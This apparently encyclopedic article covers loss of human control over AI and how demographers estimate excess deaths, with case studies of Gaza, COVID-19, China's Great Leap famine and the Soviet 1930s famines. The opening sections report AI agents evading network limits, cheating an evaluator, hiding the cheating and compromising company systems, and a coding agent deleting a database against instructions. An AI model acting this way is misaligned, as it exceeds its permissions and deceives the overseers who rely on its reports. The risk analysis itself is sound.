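# Loss of human control over AI and human mortality short of extinction

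## Losing control of AI, and what a death toll measures

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Most writing on the subject covers how likely this is and how soon it could happen, and far less covers what would happen to the people who lived through it. Researchers often sum up their worry in a single probability of "doom", which can mean either that every human dies or that eight billion people live on without any power over their future.

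This looseness matters when estimating deaths. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of doom at 10 percent. The first means extinction, so with 8 billion people alive, expected deaths (the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability) are 800 million. The second thinks that AI systems would take power but leave people alive in nine out of ten cases of doom, and that everyone would die in the tenth, so expected deaths are 80 million. Their estimates differ tenfold because they hold different severity distributions, meaning the probabilities they assign to each possible share of the population dying if a catastrophe happens.

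Demographers have developed methods for counting the dead during famine, mass killing and the collapse of states. No population has yet lived under AI systems that nobody controls, so applying these methods to that scenario requires some care with terms.

### Ways of losing control

In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers. They define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a similar definition, which covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, uses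 a wider definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition does not require control to be hard to regain, so a short failure could meet it.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers, users or society intend, seize effectively all power from humans. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without a seizure, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classes this as accidental loss of control, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose survival skills or control of infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Bengio and colleagues call such cases passive, and their chapter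 on loss of control deals with the active kind.

AI-enabled authoritarian rule, in which a person or small group uses AI to take or keep power over everyone else, fits none of these definitions well. It isn't strictly a loss of control, because those rulers still control the AI, but its effects on most people might be similar. For questions about how many people would die and how the rest would live, it belongs with the other two.

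Extinction risk is the probability that no humans, or almost none, survive. Existential risk is the probability of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which people may survive. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. If AI systems took over permanently and kept everyone fed and housed, that would be an existential catastrophe because humanity's prospects would be gone, but the death toll could be zero. A pandemic that killed two billion people and left the others free to rebuild would be the deadliest event in recorded history, but not an existential catastrophe.

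Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about where loss of control would lead. Some think it plausible that humanity would be marginalised or even die out. Others find such catastrophes implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to acquire the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their views differ because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do, and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues do not give separate probabilities for marginalisation and extinction, although any estimate of the death toll depends heavily on how likely each one is.

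The same review found early signs of the relevant capabilities in AI systems, though below the level that loss of control would require. The UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* later described incidents at OpenAI from May to July 2026. AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People stopped the activity, but the panel does not take this as proof that they could stop more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

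### Three degrees, measured in dollars

The most systematic attempt to grade loss of control by severity comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in its *Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
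- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. The European Union's code of practice for AI models would include it if read literally, since the code refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue against such a broad reading because ordinary software mishaps would then qualify as loss of control.

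The boundaries come from a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Twelve of these were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the twelve ended in human extinction. The other eight, all cases of bounded loss of control, included disrupted infrastructure, engineered pandemics, a large war and a cybersecurity incident. Economic damage served as a proxy for both severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The argument is that worse disasters and longer ones both cost more. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack in a 2011 United States government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The top of the scale is $550 trillion.

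Money is a poor proxy for deaths. A famine among subsistence farmers can kill many people with little effect on economic output, while an attack on a rich country's banks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and kill few. Stix and colleagues concede that the proxy may not be the best one and suggest that later researchers try measures of health or wellbeing. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. They point out that extinction may be over-represented among the twelve scenarios because it is easy to price.

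The larger gap is disempowerment, which they leave out because of its "uncertain nature". They list how to quantify it when it does not imply extinction as an open question. The omission is awkward because they describe the upper boundary of their scale as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which would include a living but powerless population. Yet every scenario they place there is an extinction. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, points out that a permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction, and could leave anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. Nobody in this literature estimates how many deaths those outcomes would involve.

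### Excess deaths

To measure the death toll of a catastrophe, demographers often estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths that occurred minus the number they would have expected without the catastrophe. They rarely count the victims one by one.

Excess deaths = (observed death rate − baseline) × population × time

The death rate usually means the crude death rate, the number of deaths per 1,000 people per year. It is called "crude" because it isn't adjusted for age, so a healthy country with an old population can have a higher rate than a poor country with a young population. Surveys in war zones often report monthly rates instead, and 2 deaths per 1,000 people per month is equivalent to 24 per 1,000 per year. The baseline is the death rate that the demographer assumes would have occurred without the crisis.

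In an invented country of 10 million people, the annual death rate rises from 10 per 1,000 to 25 per 1,000 during a two-year crisis. Over those two years 500,000 people die, and excess deaths are (25 − 10) / 1,000 × 10 million × 2, or 300,000. A demographer who distrusts the old registers because they missed many infant deaths might set the normal rate at 15 instead, which would reduce the estimate of excess deaths to 200,000.

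| Assumed baseline (deaths per 1,000 per year) | Excess deaths over two years |
|---|---|
| 8 | 340,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 |
| 12 | 260,000 |
| 15 | 200,000 |

Half a million people died in every row, but each one-point change in the baseline changes the toll by 20,000. Events during the crisis can't show which row is right, because the baseline describes what would have happened without the crisis. Disputes over the toll of China's famine of 1959–61 are largely about which baseline to use.

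The choice of baseline matters more when the death rate rises less. If the rate in the invented country had risen only to 12, a baseline of 10 would give 40,000 excess deaths and a baseline of 11 would give 20,000. The same one-point difference changed the first toll by less than a tenth. Slow crises that raise death rates only slightly are therefore the hardest to measure, even when they last for decades and kill more people in total than a short famine.

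The population figure can also be wrong. If two million people flee the invented country at the start, and a surveyor finds a death rate of 25 among those who stayed, that rate should be multiplied by 8 million. This gives 240,000 excess deaths instead of 300,000. Using the last census would overstate the toll by a quarter.

### Violent deaths, indirect deaths and lost births

An excess-death estimate includes both violent and indirect deaths. Violent deaths are those from deliberate injury, such as shooting, bombing or execution. Indirect deaths come from hunger, disease or lost medical care that the crisis causes, such as when a diabetic can no longer get insulin or a child dies of measles in a camp. A count of bodies with wounds misses indirect deaths. But an excess-death estimate alone cannot establish whether anyone was killed by another person, or by whom.

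Lost births are births that would have happened without the crisis. The birth rate falls in famines and wars because couples separate, postpone marriage or become infertile from hunger. If it dropped from 30 to 20 per 1,000 in the invented country, 200,000 fewer children would be born over the two years. A census taken afterwards would show the population about 500,000 short of its projected size, and 200,000 of that shortfall would be lost births. Writers who want a large number sometimes report the whole shortfall as a death toll. Lost births can be a harm, but a careful account reports them separately from deaths.

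### Life expectancy in Gaza

A death toll also leaves out the ages of the people who died. A thousand deaths among people in their eighties add as much to the total as a thousand among schoolchildren. Demographers can account for this difference by calculating years of life lost, which is the sum of the years that each person who died could otherwise have expected to live. The 300,000 excess deaths in the invented country would amount to 2.4 million years of life lost if they fell mostly on old people with eight years left on average, and 15 million if they fell on children and young adults with fifty years left.

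Period life expectancy at birth, a related measure that people often misread, is the average age at death in an imaginary group of people who spend their whole lives under the death rates of one particular year. It does not predict how long babies born that year will live, since death rates may fall in later years. A crisis can lower it surprisingly far. In a population where everybody normally dies at exactly 75, a war that adds a death rate *h* at every age changes life expectancy to (1 − e^(−75*h*)) / *h*. If *h* = 0.02, or 20 extra deaths per 1,000 people per year, life expectancy drops by 36 years to about 39, although the war kills only about 2 percent of the population that year. The drop is so large because the calculation assumes that the war continues throughout the imaginary group's lives.

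A recent example is the Gaza Strip, where Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, estimate that life expectancy was 42.3 years in 2023, down from an average of 75.0 in 2012–2019. That is 34.4 years below the forecast for 2023 without conflict deaths (95 percent credible interval 31.7 to 37.3). The 2023 estimate covers nine months of low-level conflict and less than three months of intensive war. For the first full year of the war, October 2023 to October 2024, the estimated loss is 47.4 years, which leaves a life expectancy of 29.3.

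Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues forecast ordinary mortality from 2012–2019 records, then add conflict deaths by age and sex. They estimate conflict deaths by dividing the reported toll by a reporting rate, the share of true deaths that reach the official count. If 20,000 deaths are on record and the reporting rate is 0.6, the true number is about 33,000. They use a range of plausible rates, taken from an earlier comparison of overlapping hospital lists and other records of the dead, and carry the uncertainty into the final result.

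Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues' total of 78,318 conflict deaths in Gaza by the end of 2024 (70,614 to 87,504) is well supported, since a separate household survey found 75,200 violent deaths for almost the same period. The life-expectancy figures depend more on assumptions. When they allowed for the possibility that officials had overcounted deaths, estimated life expectancy rose by about ten years. The split between the sexes is even less certain. Female life expectancy in 2023 could be anywhere from 44.3 to 65.8 years, depending on which source is used for the ages and sexes of the dead.

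The model takes ordinary mortality from a peacetime forecast, so it includes no extra deaths from hunger, untreated illness or dirty water. The loss of 34.4 years reflects only direct conflict deaths, and any indirect deaths would add to it.

### COVID-19 and countries without records

Governments worldwide reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) put global excess deaths for the same two years at 18.2 million, about three times as many. Reported deaths fell short because many patients died without a test, death registers were incomplete, countries defined a COVID-19 death differently, and some governments seem to have had political motives for a low count.

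For the 74 countries and territories with weekly or monthly records of all deaths, Wang and colleagues mostly just subtracted the deaths expected without the pandemic from the deaths recorded. They first excluded recent periods with incomplete counts. In the United States, for example, deaths take around 20 weeks to be registered almost in full, so the counts for the latest weeks are always too low. They also excluded the weeks of a heat wave in western Europe in the summer of 2020, because deaths from the heat would have been counted as pandemic deaths. To estimate expected deaths, they combined six statistical models, giving more weight to those that had better predicted data not used to fit them.

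Most of the 191 countries and territories in the study had no such records. Using the places with good data, the researchers related excess mortality to 15 other variables, including the share of people with antibodies to the virus and an index of access to health care, and used the relationship to predict excess deaths elsewhere. India had partial records. The researchers compared civil registration data from 12 states for some months of the pandemic with data from the same months of 2018 and 2019, after correcting for unregistered deaths. They estimated 4.07 million excess deaths in India, the most of any country.

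So much of the world total is a model's prediction. Wang and colleagues give an uncertainty interval of 17.1 to 19.6 million. *The Economist* built its own model with a different technique and reached almost the same central figure, 18.0 million, with an interval of 12.9 to 21.0 million. The wider interval is easier to defend because the total depends so heavily on countries without usable records.

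The total is also a net figure. Lockdowns probably prevented some road deaths, and overstretched hospitals probably caused some deaths among people who put off treatment. Wang and colleagues could not separate these indirect effects from deaths caused by infection.

The 18.2 million deaths over the two years amount to 1.2 per 1,000 people per year. This is a small rise in the death rate compared with those in famines and wars, but the toll was enormous because the rise applied to more than 7.5 billion people. For the same reason, a worldwide error of 0.1 per 1,000 per year in the baseline death rate would change the total by about 1.5 million deaths.

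## China, 1959–61: how the assumed normal death rate changes the toll

The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed more people than any other on record. Demographers' estimates range from about 18 million to 32.5 million excess deaths. Two widely read histories put the toll at 36 million and 45 million, and a Chinese mathematician puts it below 4 million. Most of the disagreement is about how many deaths went unregistered and what death rate to treat as normal.

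### How false harvest reports led to famine

In the spring of 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly by mobilising peasant labour. By November, 99 percent of rural households had reportedly joined communes, which owned the land, ran the farm work and fed their members in communal canteens. Local officials' careers depended on big harvests, so they exaggerated their output, and their reports for 1958 added up to more than 500 million tonnes of grain. *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (Peng 1987) estimates the true figure at about 200 million.

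The false reports did damage in two ways. Leaders in Beijing came to believe that China had more grain than it could eat, and told the communes to plant less. The area under grain shrank by 14 percent in 1959. Output fell in 20 provinces that year, and in 15 of them the smaller area accounted for at least half of the fall. The government also took a larger share of the crop. Before the Leap it had taken about 25 percent of the harvest and kept 16 percent after selling some back to villages. In 1959 it took 39.7 percent and kept 28 percent. On Peng's figures, this left the countryside with about 122 million tonnes in 1959, a quarter less than the 164 million it had in 1957, although the harvest had fallen by only an eighth.

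In Sichuan, the province with the most deaths, the poor harvest mattered more than the extra procurement. Rural grain per head fell from 197 kilograms in 1957 to 133 in 1959, and people needed about 200. Bramall calculates in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* that if the state had taken only its 1957 share of the harvest, the figure would still have been no higher than 155. Bad weather explains little of the 1959 shortage. Natural disasters damaged 9.6 percent of China's sown area that year, the same share as in 1956 and 1957, though they damaged far more in 1960 and 1961.

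Mao believed the reports at first. On a visit to Hebei province in August 1958, he asked what one county would do with all its extra food, as the political scientist James C. Scott recounts in the London Review of Books. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party conference in Lushan in the summer of 1959. Mao denounced him as a traitor to the party, and a purge of dissenters spread down to the villages. After that, few officials would report bad news. Mao received a frank account of mass starvation only in October 1960, from Xinyang in Henan province, where more than a million people had already died. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, learned how bad things were when he went back to his home village in the spring of 1961 and questioned the peasants himself.

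Historians still argue over how much Mao knew before then. The economist Mao Yushi writes in *Lessons from China's Great Famine* (2014) that Mao Zedong received reports of famine throughout 1959 and 1960 and ignored them. China exported 4.15 million tonnes of food in the first year of the famine, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year. The economic historian Ó Gráda, in *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), thinks the leadership grasped the scale late, and distinguishes "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" from knowingly starving millions. These accounts can be reconciled, because by the time of the Lushan conference Mao must have known about serious food shortages, but he had just made it dangerous for anyone to tell him how many people were dying. According to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014), the prevailing view at a conference of party officials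 in January 1962 was still that some people had died of malnutrition in isolated districts, mainly because of natural disasters.

### Who died, and of what

City residents received a fixed grain ration whatever the harvest, while peasants lived on what the state left them. In Anhui, where the death rate rose higher than in any other province, it increased 3.6-fold in urban areas and almost eightfold in rural areas. Ó Gráda takes these figures from local gazetteers (official histories of counties and towns), which probably leave out some deaths.

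In most famines, infectious disease kills more people than starvation, but in China's the reverse seems to have been true. The most detailed study of causes of death, Yixin Chen's work on public health records from Anhui, found that most victims died of starvation or oedema, the swelling that comes with severe malnutrition. Chen argues that the records understate deaths from dysentery and malaria, but still considers starvation the main cause. According to Ó Gráda, the only famines before the 1950s with this pattern were wartime ones in places with effective public health systems, such as Leningrad in 1941–43. He suggests that China's health campaigns, which had nearly eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera by 1958, may explain the pattern in China.

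Some victims died by violence. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter estimates that local officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Ó Gráda finds the evidence of terror compelling but calls the number a weakly supported guess.

### What the death registers give

Outsiders had few reliable statistics until the early 1980s. The first clear sign of the famine's scale came in 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analysed newly released official data.

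The official death rate rose from 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 to 14.6 in 1959 and 25.4 in 1960, then fell to 14.2 in 1961. With 10.8 as the baseline and a population of about 650 million, this comes to 14 million excess deaths over the three years. But Peng cites an estimate that local officials registered only about 64 percent of deaths in 1958–62.

The right correction depends on how complete the death registers were before the famine. If officials had always missed 36 percent of deaths, the normal death rate was about 17 per 1,000, the famine rates were higher than recorded in the same proportion, and the toll is 22 million. If they recorded almost every death in 1957 and began missing 36 percent only when the system broke down afterwards, the normal rate stays at 10.8 per 1,000 and the toll is 34 million. China Unofficial Archives' *Using official statistics to estimate the death toll of the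 Great Famine* reports that one Chinese researcher, Jin Hui, reached a higher toll of about 40 million from official statistics.

Peng worked province by province, using the average death rate of 1956 and 1957 as his baseline. He avoided the years just after the famine because it had killed many of the frailest people, which would have made the death rate unusually low for a while. In the 14 provinces with usable records, he found 14.2 million excess deaths, more than half of them in Sichuan. Those 14 provinces held 61 percent of China's people. He assumed that the rest of the country had fared about the same on average, which gave a national total of 23 million. He called this a very rough estimate. It rests on few provinces, and Anhui was not among those with full records.

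### Censuses, surveys and lost births

Demographers can also use China's censuses of 1953, 1964 and 1982 to estimate deaths. The 1953 population, plus births and minus deaths, must equal the 1964 population, so demographers who know the births can work out how many deaths officials missed. Their best source for births is a 1982 survey in which interviewers asked more than 310,000 women about every child they had borne. *Famine in China, 1958-61* (Ashton, Hill and colleagues, 1984) used demographic evidence of this kind to estimate almost 30 million premature deaths. The method doesn't remove the baseline problem, because two censuses can only show the total number of deaths between them. A demographer who assigns too few of those deaths to the years outside the famine will assign too many to the famine.

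Mao Yushi made a simpler calculation. He extended the population trend of the 1950s to 1961 and found that China had about 52 million fewer people than the trend predicted. He estimated that 16 million of these were lost births and counted the other 36 million as deaths. Both the trend and the number of lost births are uncertain. His trend line curves upwards, which implies that growth would have kept accelerating. A straight line that adds the 1954–58 average of 14.4 million people a year would give about 28 million deaths, with the same 16 million lost births. Peng estimates about 25 million lost or postponed births for 1958–62, which would reduce Mao Yushi's 36 million deaths to 27 million.

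The surveys also provide evidence about deaths that is independent of the registers. *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine* (Zhao and Reimondos, 2012) uses a second survey, from 1988, which recorded when children had died, to estimate child mortality in six of the worst-hit provinces. Infant mortality there rose from just under 120 per 1,000 births in 1957 to 228 in 1960. At 1957 death rates, 76 percent of children would have lived to age 10, compared with only 59 percent at 1959 rates. The true figures were probably worse, because only surviving women could be interviewed, and children whose mothers died in the famine were more likely to die too. The surveys did not cover adult deaths, so they cannot give a national toll on their own.

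### From 32.5 million to 45 million

Cao Shuji's 2005 estimate of 32.5 million deaths, based on local gazetteers, is the highest in the specialists' range. The journalist Yang Jisheng gives 36 million in *Tombstone* (2008), which draws on provincial and national documents and interviews.

Dikötter's minimum of 45 million builds on Cao's total of 32.5 million. He found higher death tolls in party archives than in the gazetteers, so he raised Cao's total. Ó Gráda describes this as adding 50 percent, though the increase is closer to 40 percent. Dikötter argues that the archives are trustworthy because officials had nothing to gain by reporting extra deaths. Bramall replies that they did have something to gain, since a village with more deaths could ask to hand over less grain. In the London Review of Books, Scott calls the estimate "not preposterous" but notes that it is about 10 million higher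 than most experts' estimates.

### Was 10 per 1,000 normal?

The archives do not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so Dikötter had to assume a normal death rate, and he chose 10 per 1,000 a year. Ó Gráda considers this implausibly low. He thinks the rate was about 25 just after the revolution of 1949, and doubts that any government could have cut it to 10 in less than a decade. He points out that if the Communists had done so, they would have saved over thirty million lives before the famine began. This is consistent with a steady fall from 25 to 10 over eight years, which would prevent 36 million deaths in a population of 600 million. A historian who uses the lower rate to reach a higher famine toll must therefore also accept that Mao's government had already saved these lives.

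The official figures show a smaller but still remarkable fall in the death rate, from 20 per 1,000 in 1949 to 10.8 in 1957. Health did improve quickly in those years. Bianco (2011), in *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, notes that infant mortality fell by two-thirds on official figures, which he suspects are exaggerated. The fertility surveys give a reason to doubt the official death rate too. In the six provinces that Zhao and Reimondos studied, the official rate averaged about 11 per 1,000 in 1957, but the surveys indicate that 24 percent of children there would die before age 10 at that year's death rates. With about 34 births per 1,000 people, deaths before age 10 would account for about 8 per 1,000, leaving 3 for everyone older, which is hard to believe of poor peasants. A government sample survey in 1957 also found a higher death rate in rural counties, 13.4 per 1,000.

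In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the toll by 0.65 million deaths a year, or almost 2 million over three years. The table uses an assumed total of 55 million deaths from all causes in 1959–61, which is what the official death rates imply if officials registered 64 percent of deaths.

| Assumed normal death rate (per 1,000 per year) | Excess deaths, 1959–61 |
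|---|---|
| 10 | 35.5 million |
| 12 | 31.6 million |
| 14 | 27.7 million |
| 16 | 23.8 million |
| 18 | 19.9 million |

These baselines alone produce almost the full range of the specialists' estimates. Rates between 13 and 17 fit the surveys better than 10 and give tolls of about 22 to 30 million. Dikötter's count of 45 million covers 1958 to 1962. Raising the baseline from 10 to 15 over four years would remove 13 million deaths and reduce his total to 32 million. This is only a rough guide, because he reached his total by scaling up Cao's.

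A baseline can also be too high. Death rates were falling before the famine and would probably have kept falling, so using a fixed rate from 1957 undercounts the excess deaths. Bramall adds that without the famine more babies would have been born and some would have died in infancy, so the number of "normal" deaths also depends on a guess about births. He expects scholars will never agree on a toll.

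### Sun Jingxian's 3.66 million

Sun Jingxian, a mathematician at Shandong University, argues that most of the missing people never died. Global Voices' *Don't Say Millions Starved During China's Great Famine, Try Nutritional Death Instead* (2013) reported that his estimate of about 2.5 million "nutritional deaths" caused outrage on the Chinese social network Weibo in September 2013. In 2016, Sun raised the figure to 3.66 million in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959-1961)*.

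Sun's argument starts from a real flaw in the data. China's registered population fell by 13.5 million in 1960 and 1961, but registered deaths exceeded registered births by only about half a million. Sun attributes the gap to migration. Millions of peasants moved to the cities in the late 1950s but stayed on their village registers, so they were counted twice until officials removed the duplicates. The government later sent millions of workers back to the countryside, and many did not register there until the 1970s. Sun finds 26.44 million unexplained disappearances from the registers in 1960–64 and 26.45 million unexplained additions in the other years between 1954 and 1982, and concludes that they were largely the same people. But unregistered deaths during the famine and unregistered births in other years would produce the same pattern. For Sun's account to be right, the 1964 census must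 also have missed nearly 15 million living people.

Yang Jisheng asked what these unregistered people ate, since rations depended on registration. Sun answers that this was true only in cities, and that villagers earned a share of the collective's grain by working. This reply is fair for ordinary years but less convincing for villages that had no grain to share.

Even if Sun is right about migration, his low toll depends on how he treats deaths. Officials registered 36 million deaths in 1959–61, about 14.5 million more than expected at the official baseline of 10.8 deaths per thousand people a year. Sun raises the baseline to about 13, which removes 4 million from the excess. He then subtracts another 6.75 million, arguing that these people had died before 1959 but that officials did not remove them from the registers until the famine. He adds nothing for unregistered famine deaths. His result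 is also very sensitive to the baseline. With his count of deaths, the official baseline would give a toll of 8 million, and a baseline of 15 would give a toll of zero.

The fertility surveys provide the strongest demographic evidence against Sun, because migration paperwork cannot explain mothers' reports of their children's deaths. Sun's adjusted figures imply that China's death rate was only 19 percent higher in 1960 than in 1957. In the six provinces that Zhao and Reimondos studied, which held more than a quarter of China's people, infant mortality rose by about 90 percent and mortality between the ages of 1 and 4 by about 60 percent. If adult mortality there rose at least as sharply, those provinces alone would account for most or all of Sun's increase, leaving few excess deaths for the rest of the country.

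## The Soviet Union in the 1930s: counting deaths from falsified and secret records

Famine killed millions of people in the Soviet Union between 1932 and 1934, most of them in Ukraine, Russia and Kazakhstan. In 1937–38 the political police shot nearly 700,000 more, in a campaign historians call the Great Terror. Joseph Stalin's government concealed both by suppressing one census, falsifying the next and keeping reports of executions from its own statisticians. Historians could check their estimates against the original records only after the archives opened in the late 1980s.

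The famine grew out of the forced collectivisation of farming. As Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015) describe in *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe*, the government wanted grain to feed industrial workers and to sell abroad for machinery, and set delivery quotas that many villages could not meet. In Ukraine, officials responded by confiscating all the grain and often all other food. A directive of 22 January 1933 then barred Ukrainian peasants from leaving for Russia or Belarus to look for food.

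### Two censuses

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million, though his statisticians estimated 160.5 million. When the head of the statistical office discussed the figure with him, Stalin replied that he himself knew which number to give, according to a former employee's memoirs cited in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts 2001). In December 1935 Stalin claimed a natural increase of about 3 million a year. If both claims had been true, the country would have had about 177 million people by the census of January 1937, but census takers counted 162 million. In Ukraine they counted 28.4 million civilians, half a million fewer than in 1926.

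The government declared the census defective, destroyed part of the material and locked away the rest. Von Geldern recounts in *The Lost Census* that the police shot Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical office, in September 1937, and his assistants soon after. Two more heads of the office were killed during the Terror, and other census organisers were imprisoned or exiled. Demographers who later saw the surviving results concluded that Kraval's staff had done their work well and had missed perhaps 0.4 percent of the population.

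The new management held another census in January 1939. Stalin announced a population of 170 million, evidently before he had the results, and the statisticians had to reach it. Tolts shows how they did so in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*. The lowest modern estimate of their actual count is 167.6 million. They added people from forms meant to catch anyone the census takers had missed, in many cases probably without good reason, then raised the total by another 1 percent, to 170.6 million, for a supposed undercount.

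The statisticians also filled the gaps in Ukraine and Kazakhstan by reassigning the census forms of 758,743 prisoners, most likely from labour camps in northern and eastern Russia. Ukraine received 383,563 of them, all men, whom the statisticians listed as villagers. In Kazakhstan the reassigned prisoners made up 6.1 percent of the official population.

*The Great Famine*, by Vallin, Meslé and colleagues, reports that inspectors from Moscow also altered the death registers, systematically changing "from starvation" to "cause of death unknown" or "from exhaustion". But they did not remove the deaths, so the registers still show a huge peak in 1933.

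### Rebuilding Ukraine's population

Rudnytskyi and colleagues used a method called population reconstruction. It uses the same identity as the census estimates for China, with migration added:

Population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

The difficulty is that in the Soviet case every one of these numbers needed correcting first.

Rudnytskyi and colleagues first corrected the censuses. They added about 243,000 young children to the 1926 count, because it contained fewer children under five than the birth and death records implied. They raised the 1937 count by 0.43 percent, other demographers' estimate for the whole Soviet Union. They removed the borrowed prisoners and most of the padding from the 1939 count, which lowered Ukraine's total from 30.9 to 30.1 million.

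Rudnytskyi and colleagues next corrected the figures for births and deaths. Even in good years, registrars missed many babies who died soon after birth. Ukrainian statisticians had measured this gap around 1930 by comparing their figures with those of Hungary, where infant mortality was similar but record-keeping was better. They assumed that the ratio of Ukrainian to Hungarian mortality was the same before six months of age as after. Rudnytskyi and colleagues used this method to estimate the missing infant deaths, and from those the missing births. They then made a proportionally smaller correction for deaths at older ages. They also added the victims of the Terror to the deaths for 1937 and 1938, because the monthly death figures for those years showed no trace of the executions.

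Migration was the hardest part to estimate because cities registered arrivals and departures but villages did not. Rudnytskyi and colleagues pieced together rural migration from archives and published studies. By their count, 3.4 million people moved from Ukraine's villages to its towns between 1927 and 1938. The state expelled 364,000 people from the republic as kulaks, its name for better-off peasants, and sent 285,000 villagers to labour camps. Another 576,000 peasants left under duress. The government also brought 138,000 settlers from Russia and Belarus into villages that the famine had emptied. Ukraine's net loss to migration was about 718,000 people.

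These corrections could not fix the rural death registers for 1932–34, when registration partly collapsed. Rudnytskyi and colleagues therefore calculated rural deaths in those years as the remainder after filling in every other term in the identity. The same calculation for all of Ukraine is below, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| Ukraine, 1927–38 | Thousands |
|---|---|
| Population on 1 January 1927 | 29,316 |
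| Plus births | 11,685 |
| Minus net emigration | 718 |
| Minus population on 1 January 1939 | 30,114 |
| Deaths in all twelve years | 10,170 |
| Minus deaths in the nine years outside the famine | 4,730 |
| Deaths in 1932–34 | 5,439 |
| Minus deaths expected without famine | 1,497 |
| Excess deaths | 3,942 |

They calculated expected deaths by assuming that, without a famine, the death rate at each age would have moved in a straight line from its 1931 level to its 1935 level. The assumed normal death rate shifts estimates of the toll of China's famine by millions, but it matters little here. About 139 of every 1,000 people in Ukraine died in 1933, and adding one death per 1,000 a year to the baseline would lower the three-year toll by only about 90,000.

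Migration matters much more, because the researchers count every emigrant they miss as a famine death. One earlier historian put Ukraine's net emigration over the same twelve years at 1.3 million. If that were right, the toll would fall by almost 600,000. Rudnytskyi and colleagues think the true number of excess deaths is probably within 5 percent of their estimate, or about 200,000 either way, which seems optimistic.

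### The toll in Ukraine, Russia and Kazakhstan

The 3.9 million excess deaths, which Rudnytskyi and colleagues call "direct losses", amount to about 13 percent of Ukraine's 1933 population. Adding their "indirect losses" of 0.6 million lost births produces the figure of 4.5 million that some accounts give for the famine. Nine-tenths of the excess deaths occurred in 1933, mostly between March and August. The lost births were spread almost evenly over 1933 and 1934, because many of the children whom starving couples did not conceive in 1933 would have been born the next year.

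More men died than women (2.4 million compared with 1.5 million), and children under ten accounted for about a quarter of the excess deaths in 1933. At that year's death rates, life expectancy at birth was 5 years for males and 8 for females.

About 3.65 million of the dead were villagers and fewer than 300,000 were townspeople, but this split is less certain than the total because starving peasants walked to the cities and died there. Registrars marked 17.6 percent of the urban deaths they recorded in 1933 as those of non-residents, and nobody knows how many others they missed or misclassified.

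*Regional variations of 1932–34 famine losses in Ukraine*, by Wolowyna, Plokhy and colleagues, repeats the reconstruction for each of Ukraine's regions. Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues (2020) extend it to Russia in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses*.

| Region | Excess deaths, 1932–34 | Per 100 people in 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 1,111,000 | 20.0 |
| Kharkiv | 1,038,000 | 19.1 |
| Vinnytsia | 546,000 | 12.6 |
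| Moldavian republic (then part of Ukraine) | 68,000 | 12.0 |
| Odesa | 327,000 | 10.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 368,000 | 10.2 |
| Chernihiv | 254,000 | 9.1 |
| Donetsk | 231,000 | 5.4 |
| All Ukraine | 3,943,000 | 13.3 |
| Russia, without Kazakhstan | 3,322,000 | 3.2 |

Historians disagree about why some regions fared much worse than others. Some hold that the famine had the same causes everywhere and that people died where the state took the most grain. Ukraine does not fit this well, since its main grain regions, Odesa and Dnipropetrovsk, lost about half as large a share of their people as Kyiv and Kharkiv. Donetsk is easier to explain, because key industries, including those of the Donets coalfield, had priority for rations. The 40 percent of ration-holders in the top two categories received nearly 80 percent of the food.

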